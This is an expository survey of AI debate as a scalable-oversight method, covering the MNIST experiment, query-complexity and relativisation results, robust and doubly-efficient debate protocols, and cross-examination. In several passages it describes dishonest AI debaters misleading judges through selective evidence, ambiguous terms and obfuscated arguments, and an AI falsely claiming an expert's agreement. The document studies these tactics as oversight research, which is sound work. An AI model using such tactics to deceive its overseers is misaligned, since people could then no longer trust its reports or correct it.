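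Researchers still think they need to show that winning is linked to honesty. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl (2025) sets out how a company might argue that an AI research agent won't sabotage its work. The argument rests on four claims, one of which is that a system that debates well is mostly honest. UK AISI considers debate one of the most promising approaches to scalable oversight but says every current debate protocol is insufficient in some way.

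### An experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images from MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge saw only a few pixels that the debaters chose. This advantage in knowledge stood in for the advantage in intelligence that a future AI system might have over a person.

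Before any debates took place, the experimenters trained the judge, a neural network, to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly with 6 random pixels and 48.2% with 4. The experimenters kept the judge fixed during the debates, because training it then would have required telling it the right answers.

In the main version, one debater named the true digit and the other named a false one. They took turns revealing non-black pixels, and the judge chose whichever digit fitted the pixels better. The debaters were untrained search programs that simulated 10,000 continuations per move and could query the judge's network. The liar could pick any of the nine false digits, and it won on a picture if any of them succeeded. This makes the debate results comparable with the judge's unaided accuracy, since the true digit had to beat all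 nine alternatives in both cases.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar may change its story | Debate, liar names its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest debater's advantage depended heavily on making the liar declare a digit at the start. Without that requirement, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, who could steer the judge towards whichever false digit best fit the pixels. The state hashes in refereed delegation similarly stop a server from changing its account of the computation later. Moving second also helped the honest debater, which won 90.4% of games with 6 pixels and a declared lie, compared with 87.4% when it moved first.

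Most of the successful lies involved 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, perhaps because the debaters could reveal only non-black pixels. This rule kept an honest debater from refuting an 8 by pointing to a black spot where an 8 would have a white line.

The experiment showed that a judge who sees evidence chosen by two opponents can do better than one who sees the same amount of evidence chosen at random. It couldn't show much about arguments in language. Every pixel was genuine, so the liar could mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show, whereas a speaker can also invent facts, use vague words or make an invalid inference sound valid. The debaters had no claims to break into smaller claims, and they didn't have to understand each other. The judge had no prior opinions, and anyone looking at the whole picture could have read the digit.

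The experimenters also decided in advance which debater would lie, so the results don't show whether two trained debaters would choose honesty. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), Kovařík followed up the experiment by using debate to train an image classifier. Experiments with debates in language came later.

### How much of a debate the judge must read

A debate of polynomial length can still be far too long for a person to read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore ask how little of it the judge can read and still reach the right verdict. They define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits the judge can read and always decide correctly, provided the honest debater plays well. The judge may choose each bit after seeing the previous ones. Bits read from the question and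 from the debate both count, but the debate itself can be any length.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the output of a circuit with s two-input logic gates. Alice says the output is 0 and Bob says it is 1. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob then names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs, or points out that Alice's list gives 1 as the output. The judge reads the number of the gate Bob named, which takes log₂(s) bits. The judge then reads Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs, and checks whether the gate's value follows from the inputs. In total, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits.

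For a circuit with 2^30 gates, Alice has to write more than a billion bits, but the judge reads only 30 + 3 = 33. If the true output is 0, Alice can give the correct value for every gate, and Bob has no error to point to. If the true output is 1 and she writes 0, at least one of her gate values must be wrong. The judge finishes with the same kind of one-step check as in refereed delegation, but one long message and one pointer replace the halving search.

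The method can also shorten the judge's work in any other debate of polynomial length. Ordinarily, the judge reads the whole debate and then runs a polynomial-time computation to reach a verdict. A circuit with a polynomial number of gates, say n^c for a question of n bits, can do that computation. So Alice can end the debate by listing the values of all the gates, which amounts to claiming how the judge would have ruled. Bob names a faulty gate, and the judge checks only that gate, reading c·log n + 3 bits instead of the whole debate.

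Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that a judge who reads O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times log n, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by giving the machine a polynomial-length string of advice, which may depend on the length of the question but not on the question itself. To show that the judge can decide no problems outside this class, they observe that a judge who reads only c·log n bits can reach at most about n^c different places in the text, across all possible values of those bits. The debaters can therefore leave out the rounds the judge never looks at, and a polynomial-size table describing everything the judge might do can serve as the advice.

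A similar count gives a lower bound on how many bits the judge must read. If the answer can depend on any of the n bits of the question, the judge must read each of them in some debate. A judge who reads k bits has at most 2^k − 1 possible places to look, so the judge needs at least log n bits. Randomness barely helps, since a randomised judge with an error rate of at most 1/3 still needs at least log n − 3 bits.

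This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem of Condon and colleagues, in which the busy voter reads only a constant number of bits. They count only the bits read from the debate, not those read from the question, which the voter can read in full.

To decide whether a string of 2^20 bits (about a million) contains an odd number of 1s, a judge working alone has to read every bit, since changing any one of them changes the answer. A circuit can do this task with fewer than 2^20 gates, so a judge with two debaters needs to read at most 23 bits. No debate can reduce this number below 20.

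Harder problems can require more queries. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a million-bit question needs only around 20 queries however complex the problem is, but this leaves out the constant hidden in O(log n). If the judge's computation takes n³ gates, their method needs 63 bits. That is still very few, and because it is an upper bound, fewer may be enough. Proving that fewer are not enough would be difficult. A proof that a problem in NP needs at least log n + 6 bits would imply that its circuits need at least 8n gates, while the best known lower bound for such problems is about 5n.

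### What a bit costs a person

Thirty-three bits, about as much information as four letters of ordinary text, are enough for the circuit because the judge already knows its layout. Once the judge has the gate's number, they can look up its type and where its inputs come from, then use a four-row table to find what its output should be. Four letters from a contract would not be enough to decide whether a clause protects the client. For that, the judge may have to read the whole clause, several definitions elsewhere in the contract and perhaps some case law.

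The measure therefore counts the places where the judge looks, but not the effort of understanding what is there. In the social science example, "does this paper support the claim?" has a one-bit answer, but a careful judge could need a day to find it and may still get it wrong. By contrast, anyone who can read a four-row table should be able to check a logic gate correctly.

Irving and colleagues had raised a related worry in 2018 about a judge who can follow only three consecutive statements at a time in a 100-statement debate. Their theorem still holds for such a judge, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score. But they suspected that people judging this way would make more mistakes.

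A deeper obstacle is that Alice has to write out the judge's computation. She can do this for an algorithm because everyone can agree on its circuit. Nobody has a circuit for how a person decides whether an argument is convincing, so Alice has no gates to fill in and Bob has none to challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how the number of queries changes when the debaters can't see how the judge works, when a verdict requires human judgements, or when the debaters have limited computing power.

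## Human judgement as a black box

Debate theory treats human judgement as an oracle because nobody can write out how, for example, a lawyer's mind works, but anyone can show the lawyer a clause and ask whether it protects the client. The debaters and the referee follow a procedure that everyone can read, such as a checklist for reviewing a contract, and some steps require asking a person a question. The theory ignores how the person reached the answer and assumes it is correct, although real judges make mistakes.

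Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use the same oracle to represent other sources that nobody can inspect, such as search results and camera readings. Both the debaters and the referee can consult it. A person answers the referee's questions, but the debaters predict what the person would answer, using what they learned about people in training, so only the referee's questions take up human time.

A theorem relativises if it stays true when all parties can consult the same oracle. Only some of the theorems about weak referees relativise.

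### Why a person can't answer an arithmetised question

The theorem that a single prover is enough for all of PSPACE doesn't relativise. Its proof relies on arithmetisation, and a two-variable formula can show where the proof fails when the judge is human.

The formula "x and not-y" becomes the polynomial x(1 − y) if we write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "and" with multiplication and "not-y" with 1 − y. The polynomial matches the formula when x and y are 0 or 1, since it equals 1 only at x = 1 and y = 0. It also has values at other numbers. At x = 7 and y = 5 it equals 7 × (1 − 5) = −28, which means nothing as a truth value but is useful for catching lies.

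Suppose a prover claims that two of the four assignments make the formula true, when only one does. With 100 variables the referee couldn't try every assignment, so it deals with one variable at a time:

1. The referee asks for the number of true assignments as a function of x. The correct function is x(1 − 0) + x(1 − 1) = x, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1. The prover needs them to add up to 2, so it sends the constant 1 instead.
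2. The referee picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for x, say 7. The prover's function gives 1 there, while the correct one gives 7.
3. The referee asks for the function of y when x is 7. The correct one is 7(1 − y), whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 7. The prover needs them to add up to 1, so it sends 1 − y.
4. The referee picks 5 for y. The prover's function gives −4. The referee evaluates the formula itself, gets −28 and rejects the claim.

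Each variable occurs once in the formula, so the referee accepts only straight lines, and two different straight lines cross at most once. This prover would have gone undetected only if the referee had picked x = 1 or y = 1, which happens about 2% of the time. Against a referee who could pick only 0 or 1, it would have gone undetected three times out of four. The full protocol for PSPACE also turns "for all" and "there exists" into arithmetic, with extra steps to keep the polynomials simple.

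Suppose a lawyer replaces the formula and says whether clause x protects client y, where there are two clauses and two clients, each numbered 0 and 1. Everything works as before until the last step, when the referee has to find out whether clause 7 protects client 5, neither of which exists.

The referee can't work out the missing value from a few ordinary answers either. If the lawyer says yes only for clause 1 and client 0, her answers match x(1 − y), and the value at (7, 5) is −28. If she also says yes for clause 0 and client 1, they match x(1 − y) + (1 − x)y, and the value is −58. Changing one answer changes the value, so the referee would have to ask about every combination. That takes four questions here and about a million with 20 variables.

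### Which results survive an oracle

The formula game never leads to such questions, because its players set each variable to true or false. If the formula contains a lawyer's judgement, the referee ends up asking the lawyer an ordinary question. The proof that debate can decide everything in PSPACE therefore works for any oracle.

The halving search works too. If the last disputed step is a call to the oracle, the referee reads the question, asks the person and compares the answer with the two claims. Alice can also still write down every value and have Bob point to a faulty one, but the referee must then read the whole question behind the disputed answer, which may be a page of a contract rather than the two input bits of a logic gate.

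| Result | What the referee needs at the end | With an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Formula game | The formula's value for one true-or-false assignment | Holds |
| Halving search | The result of one machine step | Holds |
| Pointing to one faulty value | That value and what it was computed from | Holds |
| One prover for all of PSPACE | A polynomial's value at arbitrary numbers | False for almost every oracle |
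| Feige and Kilian's private games | A polynomial's value at arbitrary numbers | The proof fails |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the techniques behind Feige and Kilian's theorems on private questioning as non-relativising. This means the known proof doesn't work with a human judge, though someone might still find one that does. The one-round protocols for delegating shallow circuits have the same problem, because they turn every gate into a polynomial and we have no polynomial for human judgement.

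*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a rule of thumb that UK AISI's alignment team put forward in 2025: to be relevant to AI safety, a theorem about interactive proofs must relativise. This is because we can ask people questions but can't convert people into circuits or polynomials. The rule matters less where a computer can do the checking. For instance, if an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, the checker is a known program, so arithmetisation is available. Relativising is also only a minimum requirement, because an oracle represents what people can and can't judge but doesn't limit what the debaters can work out.

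Requiring protocols to relativise changes which provers the referee needs. The known protocols for PSPACE that work with any oracle use two rivals instead of a single prover. Those for NEXP use two rivals instead of two isolated allies, and let the referee question separate copies of each rival.

### One "no" among a million

Suppose a company has a million contract clauses, and Alice claims that its lawyer would approve every one. In fact, the lawyer would reject only clause 618,034. If Alice is the only prover and the referee asks the lawyer about 1,000 clauses chosen at random, the chance of finding that clause is 0.1%. For a 50% chance, the referee has to ask about 500,000 clauses.

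The referee cannot improve these odds by questioning Alice. If all the clauses were acceptable, an honest prover could convince the referee of that. Alice can send exactly what that prover would have sent, and the referee can detect a difference only by asking the lawyer about the bad clause. The lawyer's opinion of clause 618,034 doesn't affect her answers about the others, and arithmetisation would expose the lie only at points that nobody can ask her about.

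Now suppose Bob opposes Alice. He names clause 618,034, the referee asks the lawyer about it, and the lawyer rejects it. If Alice's claim had been true, the lawyer would have approved any clause Bob named, and Bob would have lost. Either way, the referee needs to ask the lawyer only one question. Bob may have to predict the lawyer's answers to all million questions to find a clause she would reject, but this takes computing time and none of the lawyer's time.

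*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) shows that the difficulty with a lone prover is general. A succinct argument is an exchange with one prover that is much shorter than the computation it checks, and it only has to be secure against provers with limited computing power. In the random oracle model (ROM), all parties can consult a function whose outputs are random. The paper proves that no succinct argument in this model can check computations that themselves consult the random function.

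Chen and colleagues explain the intuition. If a computation consults the oracle many times and its output depends on every answer being right, the referee has to check every answer, so the prover saves it no work. This holds even for computations small enough for the referee to do alone, whereas the earlier failure of IP = PSPACE concerned problems that a polynomial-time referee probably couldn't solve alone at all. For example, a legal department could review a million clauses itself, but a single untrusted prover can't reduce that work.

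### Protocols that tolerate some wrong answers

The theorem doesn't rule out computations that don't depend on every answer. Chen and colleagues look for these because they doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The definition also accounts for later questions that change as a result.

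For example, Alice might claim that the lawyer would approve at least 95% of the million clauses. If the true share is 97%, changing 1% of the answers leaves it at 96% or more, and the claim is still true. If the true share is 95.5%, the same change could make the claim false. So the claim tolerates errors in 1% of the answers only when the true share is not too close to 95%.

The cheapest protocol for robust computations uses a hash tree, as refereed delegation does:

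1. The prover runs the whole computation, records every question and answer, and sends the hash at the top of a tree built from this list.
2. The prover shows that it has a list that matches the hash, and that the procedure asks exactly these questions and accepts when it receives these answers. It does this with a succinct argument that Joe Kilian published in 1992.
3. The referee picks 2/ε random places in the list. The prover reveals the question and answer at each place, and the referee puts the same questions to the oracle. It rejects the claim if any answer differs.

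The second step needs no oracle, because it treats the recorded answers as plain data. It shows that the conclusion follows from the answers, but not that the answers are true. The last step makes it likely that few of them are false, and robustness ensures that a few false answers couldn't have changed the conclusion.

With a tolerance of 1%, the referee asks 200 questions. If more than 1% of the answers are false, the probability that all 200 checks succeed is at most 0.99^200, or about 13%. Chen and colleagues state a looser error bound of 1/2. Asking 700 questions would lower the 13% bound to less than 0.1%. The referee needs the same number of questions for a billion judgements as for a million.

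This protocol is safe only against provers that can't break the hash function. Two others also work against provers with unlimited computing power. In the table below, the permitted error is at most 2^−σ, so σ = 10 means an error of less than one in a thousand.

| Condition | Provers it is safe against | Questions to the oracle | With a 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation, no question depends on an earlier answer | All | Proportional to σ/ε | 100σ times a constant |
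| Robust computation, questions in d levels that depend on earlier levels | All | Proportional to σd/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors | 100σd times a constant and logarithmic factors |
| Robust computation, questions in any order | Those with limited computing power | 2/ε | 200 |
| Any computation, oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Those with limited computing power | 1 | 1, with no tolerance needed |

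When questions depend on earlier answers, many slightly different lists of early answers could be close to the true one, and each may lead to different later questions. A prover could switch between these lists during the checks. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover send a checksum for each level at the start. No two lists that are close enough to the true one have the same checksum, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can't switch.

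These two protocols need fewer human answers, but the referee's computing time still grows in proportion to the product of the number of judgements in the original task, the tolerance ε and the depth of the circuit. For a million judgements and a 1% tolerance, that product is 10,000 times the depth.

### Whether human conclusions are robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that changes with a few of their answers doesn't mean much. They suggest that designers could make many tasks robust by rephrasing each question, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

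The assumption suits conclusions about averages and large majorities, such as whether a support system answered most of a million customers politely. But it must hold wherever the wrong answers occur, because a dishonest prover chooses where to lie. Because people make mistakes, a conclusion should survive scattered errors. Even one that does can fail if someone falsifies the few answers that matter most.

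The contract that motivates Chen and colleagues' work is a difficult case. They want to verify that every passage is correct, the same kind of claim as Alice's about the million clauses. If a contract has at least 100 passages, one bad passage is at most 1% of the answers, so the claim isn't robust at a 1% tolerance. Small errors can also be expensive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who introduced the example, point to misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

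Asking several people doesn't solve this. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages and five lawyers read each one, giving 5,000 answers. Three false answers about the same passage, only 0.06% of the total, are enough to reverse its majority. With more lawyers, this share falls towards 0.05% but never below it. At a tolerance of 0.05%, the hash-tree protocol asks 4,000 questions, so it would take fewer questions to ask one lawyer about each of the 1,000 passages. Majorities correct occasional slips, but they don't make a claim about every passage robust enough for a spot check.

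Other forms of redundancy might do better. Chen and colleagues leave open the problem of defining when redundancy makes a task robust. They also call for experiments to find which realistic oversight tasks meet their condition.

### One question at a point between the answers

The last protocol in the table needs only one question, and it works even if a single answer can change the conclusion. It requires the oracle to be a low-degree polynomial, and the referee must be able to ask for its value at any number in a large finite set.

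The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(1) is the computation's first question to the oracle and F(1) is the claimed answer, G(2) and F(2) are the second question and answer, and so on. The prover shows that the conclusion follows from these answers. The referee then picks a random number u, gets G(u) and F(u) from the prover, and checks F(u) against the oracle's value at G(u). If F contains even one false answer, it differs from the correct polynomial at almost every point. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and 2^128 possible values of u, a false F passes with probability below 10^−30.

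But G(u) is almost never one of the questions asked during the computation. It is a point between or beyond them, like clause 7 and client 5, so the protocol has the same problem with a human judge that the proof of IP = PSPACE has.

Databases are more promising. Chen and colleagues note that a standard construction turns any database of 0s and 1s, such as the web, into a low-degree polynomial. Someone who holds the whole database can calculate the polynomial's value at any point, but the referee has to trust them to do it correctly, since a false value could hide a lie.

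Chen and colleagues see the result as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn. If a model that predicted a lawyer's answers were a low-degree polynomial, the referee could evaluate it at clause 7 and client 5. The referee would then be checking the prover against the model, so it would learn the lawyer's opinion only as far as the model predicted it correctly.

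All these protocols also assume that the referee has a description of the computation and lacks only the time to carry it out. This is true for a company that wants to know whether its contracts meet a checklist, but not for one that asks an AI system for a better way to structure a merger, because nobody has written down the steps that lead to the right answer. Chen and colleagues list the second case among their open problems.

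## Doubly-efficient debate: honest debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, which no AI system has. Trying every assignment in a formula game with 100 variables, at a billion billion per second, would take about 40,000 years, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every such formula. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) points out that debate covers fewer problems if we drop the assumption of optimal play and count only the problems that a person limited to polynomial time can verify.

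Limits on computing power can favour a liar. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed debates in which the honest debater needs only a feasible amount of computation, even if its opponent has far more.

### An idea from delegation

The term "doubly-efficient" comes from research on delegating work to a single server. In *Delegating Computation* (2017), the full version of an earlier conference paper, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum studied proofs in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time, little more than it takes to read the input. They call such a prover a "muggle", after the people without magic in Harry Potter.

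Earlier interactive proofs often needed a prover with enormous computing power. Goldreich (2018) says in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems* that this limits their practical use, except where the prover already knows something the verifier doesn't, such as the solution to a puzzle.

The known single-prover protocols use algebra that fails when some steps are human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a second prover. They describe a debate protocol by the running times of the honest debaters and the referee, and by the number of questions the referee puts to the oracle that stands for human judgement. The honest side must win with probability above 1/2, whether it is defending a true claim or attacking a false one.

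A debate is doubly-efficient if the honest debaters run in polynomial time and the referee needs far less time. The referee's time may grow only linearly with the length of the input and of a single question, and the number of questions should ideally stay constant as the task gets longer. The definition doesn't limit the dishonest debater's computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as a mathematical version of the hope that telling the truth is easier than lying.

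### A literature review with 800 judgements

Their example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. She writes a plan for a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier studies:

1. Search the literature for studies on caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks.
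3. Combine the results with a standard statistical model.
4. Measure why the results differ between studies.

The plan corresponds to the program in refereed delegation. Most of it is routine, but deciding whether a flaw is "clear" requires judgement. If the search finds 800 studies, an expert might have to assess all 800. An AI system could predict her answers instead, but it could also exclude any studies it chose and claim that she would have agreed.

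Theorem 5.1 gives a protocol for the case where the expert always gives the same answer to the same question. It uses the halving search. Debater A states what the working notes looked like at each midpoint, and debater B picks the half with the error. The referee checks the last disputed step, consulting the expert if the step involves a judgement. An honest debater in either role does little more work than carrying out the plan once or twice.

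A gives its notes in full, without hashes, so the referee has to read them. For a plan with T steps and notes of length S, the referee's time is proportional to S × log T. With a million steps and notes of 2,000 words, the referee reads about 20 sets of notes, or 40,000 words. A computer can do most of this reading, because the expert answers at most one question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with the best known single-prover protocol, by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum. That protocol takes time proportional to S² times some logarithmic factors and doesn't allow for human judgements. Whether a single-prover protocol can avoid the S² factor is an open problem.

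The other protocol (Theorem 5.3) takes fewer rounds. A writes out the entire execution of the plan, including the relevant passage from each study, a prediction of the expert's answer and every calculation. B also carries out the plan and points to one step it considers wrong. The referee checks that step the same way as a faulty gate in a circuit.

For example, A leaves out study 217 because of a supposed flaw in how the researchers assigned students to groups. B points to this entry, and the referee asks the expert about it. A loses if she sees no clear flaw, and B loses if she agrees with A. The referee needs one answer from her instead of 800, and would still need only one if there were 800,000 studies.

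Both protocols guarantee that an honest debater always wins, but only if it predicts every one of the expert's answers correctly. A debater that is right 99.9% of the time gets all 800 answers right in only 45% of debates. In the rest, A makes at least one honest mistake, and B can win by pointing to it even if the mistake doesn't affect the conclusion.

### Cross-examination

Brown-Cohen and colleagues state Theorem 5.3 for debates with cross-examination, in which each debater and the referee can question separate copies of either debater, and the copies can't communicate. The referee can also choose to read only selected parts of the debate. The transcript protocol uses this selective reading but not the copies. The protocol for uncertain judgements, described below, uses both.

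Cross-examination came out of a practical difficulty with ambiguous terms. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues report in *Writeup* (2020) that they had people at OpenAI debate tricky physics problems in front of judges who didn't know the subject. One debate was about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice together with the air, or only the ice. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water spills over only if the total displacement increases. When the opponent attacked one half of the argument, the dishonest debater chose the meaning that made that half true.

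An honest debater could explain this trick, but each argument could have at most 250 characters, and judges found such explanations hard to follow. Barnes and colleagues therefore let debaters question a copy of the opponent from the moment it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which half of the argument is under attack. If it says that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills over. If it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead. The debater can ask the same question several times and quote whichever answer helps, so the opponent can also lose the debate by answering inconsistently.

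You can easily copy a language model this way by asking the same model again with the later messages left out of its input. People can't be copied this way, so Barnes and colleagues suggested human substitutes, such as a teammate who waits outside the room and answers after reading only the earlier part of the debate.

When the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination also raises the theoretical power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. For example, A might claim a false result for a computation of 2^100 steps whose memory is too large for the judge to read, and describe the memory at the halfway point only vaguely. Some interpretations of that description fit the first half of the computation and others fit the second, so B can't show that either half contains the error. With cross-examination, B can ask a fresh copy of A for any single bit of the memory at any step.

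Suppose A has one definite false history of the computation in mind. B finds a step where this history breaks the machine's rules and steers the debate there, and the judge reads only the few bits that the step involves. If A changes one of these bits to make the step look correct, B asks a fresh copy of A for the same bit and shows the judge the contradiction. B can plan this because it is a copy of the same model and can predict A's answers. The hidden history may include a proof of exponential length that A never writes down, which allows the debate to handle problems in NEXP. Kiwi and colleagues' game for NEXP relied on a similar advantage, since one prover knew the other's strategy.

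Barnes and colleagues worried that cross-examination could make training unstable. They compared it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other. A team loses if its players choose different moves, and teammates can't coordinate in secret. Each player must therefore be predictable to its teammate but unpredictable to opponents who think exactly as it does. They suspected that such a game has no equilibrium, so whatever strategies the teams chose, at least one team would want to change.

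No real debater can search a history of 2^100 steps, so doubly-efficient debate gives up the ability to decide every problem in NEXP. It uses cross-examination on tasks the honest debater could carry out in full.

### When experts disagree

Different experts may answer the same question differently, and one expert may change her mind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by treating each answer as a random draw with a fixed probability. If three quarters of experts would see a clear flaw in study 217, asking one expert gives the answer "flaw" with probability 3/4. This makes the outcome of the whole plan random too, so the debaters argue about whether the probability of a yes is at least 2/3 or at most 1/3.

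The transcript protocol fails here. A could fill in the answer that suits it for every study, and B couldn't call any single one wrong, because some expert might have given it. A new protocol (Theorem 6.2) therefore separates the probability of an answer from the choice of the answer. At each step:

1. A states how likely a "flaw" answer is, say 75%.
2. Separate copies of the two debaters each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43.
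3. If the result is no higher than A's probability, the answer is "flaw". Since 0.43 is below 0.75, the debate continues as if an expert had seen one.
4. B can stop the debate if it thinks that A's probability is wrong. The referee then asks many people about this study and compares the share who see a flaw with A's figure. A wins if the two are close enough, and B wins otherwise.

If B never stops the debate, the final outcome of the plan decides the winner. Neither debater can bias the draw, because the sum is evenly spread between 0 and 1 as long as one number is random and independent of the other. B also can't escape an unlucky run by stopping it, since an honest A passes the test at least 98% of the time.

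A cheat could still shift every probability by an amount too small for the referee to notice, and over many steps these shifts may add up. The theorem therefore needs a condition on the plan. A plan M is K-Lipschitz if changing the experts' probabilities by at most δ changes the probability of the final outcome by less than K × δ. In symbols, where O stands for the real experts, O′ for any others and z for a question:

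|P[M says yes with O] − P[M says yes with O′]| < K × (largest difference over all z between P[O(z) = yes] and P[O′(z) = yes])

When K is small, slight changes in the answers have little effect on the outcome. A plan that outputs the answer to a single question has a K of about 1. Suppose instead that a plan outputs yes only if experts pass all 800 studies. If each study passes with probability 99.95%, the output is yes 67% of the time, but if cheating lowers each probability to 99.85%, it is yes only 30% of the time. A shift of 0.1 percentage points in each answer reverses the more likely verdict and changes the probability of yes by about 36.9 points, so K must be at least 369.

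A plan that depends only on whether experts pass most of the studies is less sensitive. If each study passes with probability 70%, only changes that push this below about 50% matter, and a K slightly above 4 is enough.

The rules work because they force A to stay close to the true probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d = 150K, rounded up. If A is off from a true probability by 3/(4d) or more, an honest B almost certainly stops the debate and wins. If A stays closer than that at every step, the debate runs as if A had consulted different experts whose probabilities are all within 1/d of the real experts' probabilities. Since the plan is K-Lipschitz, this difference changes the probability of its outcome by less than K/d, which is at most 1/150.

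After allowing for sampling errors, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can bring the probability of a correct verdict arbitrarily close to 1. About 130 repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to 1%.

### How large a constant can be

The number of human answers in Theorem 6.2 grows with K² but not with the length of the task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it as constant when K is fixed. The protocol in their paper also gives the actual number. When B stops a debate, the referee collects

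r = 192 × d² × log 100

answers. The error bounds in the proof work out with a natural logarithm, which makes log 100 about 4.605. For K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million. Because r grows with the square of K, it comes to about 2 billion answers for K = 10 and 2.7 trillion for the plan in which all 800 studies must pass.

The referee needs this many answers because the margins are tiny. At K = 1, A loses if its stated probability differs from the measured share by 1/600 or more. If A says that 75% of experts would see a flaw in study 217 and the true figure is 76%, B can stop the debate and will almost certainly win. The referee has to estimate the share to within 1/1,200 to apply this test reliably. With only 200 experts, the estimate could easily be off by 5 percentage points.

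The paper's formula uses a simple bound on sampling error, but a sharper calculation with the same margins still needs up to 2 million answers. The referee could instead carry out the caffeine plan directly, asking an expert about each of the 800 studies. With the paper's numbers, a stopped debate saves human effort only if the plan needs more than about 20 million judgements. For larger K, the plan must be longer than a multiple of K² steps before there is any saving, so the theorem does not help with plans whose K grows as fast as the square root of their length.

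Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean 4, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. They say the Lean version uses different constants and advise readers who are unsure to trust those, so the figure of 20 million applies only to the protocol as printed in the paper. The Lean version also takes its random numbers from an outside source instead of from the debaters. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the guide to the code, the checked proof covers the protocol's correctness, counts only oracle queries as time, and leaves out memory. It also defines the Lipschitz condition slightly differently, which makes the theorem a little stronger.

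The computer check rules out mathematical mistakes within this scope, but it can't show that people's answers behave like draws with fixed probabilities. Irving announced the code in 2023 in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, calling the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step".

### When the debater writes the plan

So far the researcher has supplied the plan. She could instead ask whether caffeine improves learning and let A propose a method, justify it step by step and carry it out. Complexity theorists call such a proposal a witness, meaning a solution that someone can check once they have it.

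The debate then follows a general instruction to check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, and then to execute the plan. B can point out a bad argument for the method or a mistake in applying it. Theorem 7.1 covers definite answers and Theorem 7.2 covers random ones.

| Theorem | Setting | Honest debaters' time | Referee's time | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
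| 5.1 | Halving search, memory S | T log T | S log T | At most 1 |
| 5.3 and 7.1 | Full transcript, questions of length l | T log T | l log T | At most 1 |
| 6.2 and 7.2 | Random answers, K-Lipschitz plan | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

The table leaves out constant factors, except in the entries that read "at most 1". The times in Theorems 7.1 and 7.2 don't include finding the witness. The theorems assume that an honest A already has a good plan and only has to defend it. If a good plan exists but A can't find it, B can refute whatever A proposes, and the referee will reject a true claim. Goldreich's exception for provers that already know the solution also applies here.

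### Writing everything down

In the transcript protocols, A must produce the whole argument in steps that people can judge, although the referee reads only a small part of it. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), an AI system that writes software would therefore have to document how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

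An ordinary code review takes less effort. The reviewer says that a function gives the wrong result, the programmer traces the calculation, and the reviewer objects to one call to a software library. They may then disagree only about which version of the library is installed, and anyone can look that up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it a significant sacrifice to give up the flexibility of expanding an argument only on request. Their earlier protocols give it up because a debater with that flexibility can split an argument so that neither side can find the flaw.

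*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a follow-up by Brown-Cohen and Irving, considers a reason to think every argument could have a version that people can check. Human thinking and AI systems are both forms of computation, and according to a widely held thesis, any computation can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. But even a polynomial slowdown can be impractical. If an AI system needs 1,000 steps and the human version needs the cube of that, A has to write out a billion steps.

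The gap may be especially large for skills that a model learns in training. A model trained on millions of papers might identify a flawed study almost immediately. But justifying that judgement in steps that a person can check might require going through the evidence in those papers, and the argument could become as long as the training data.

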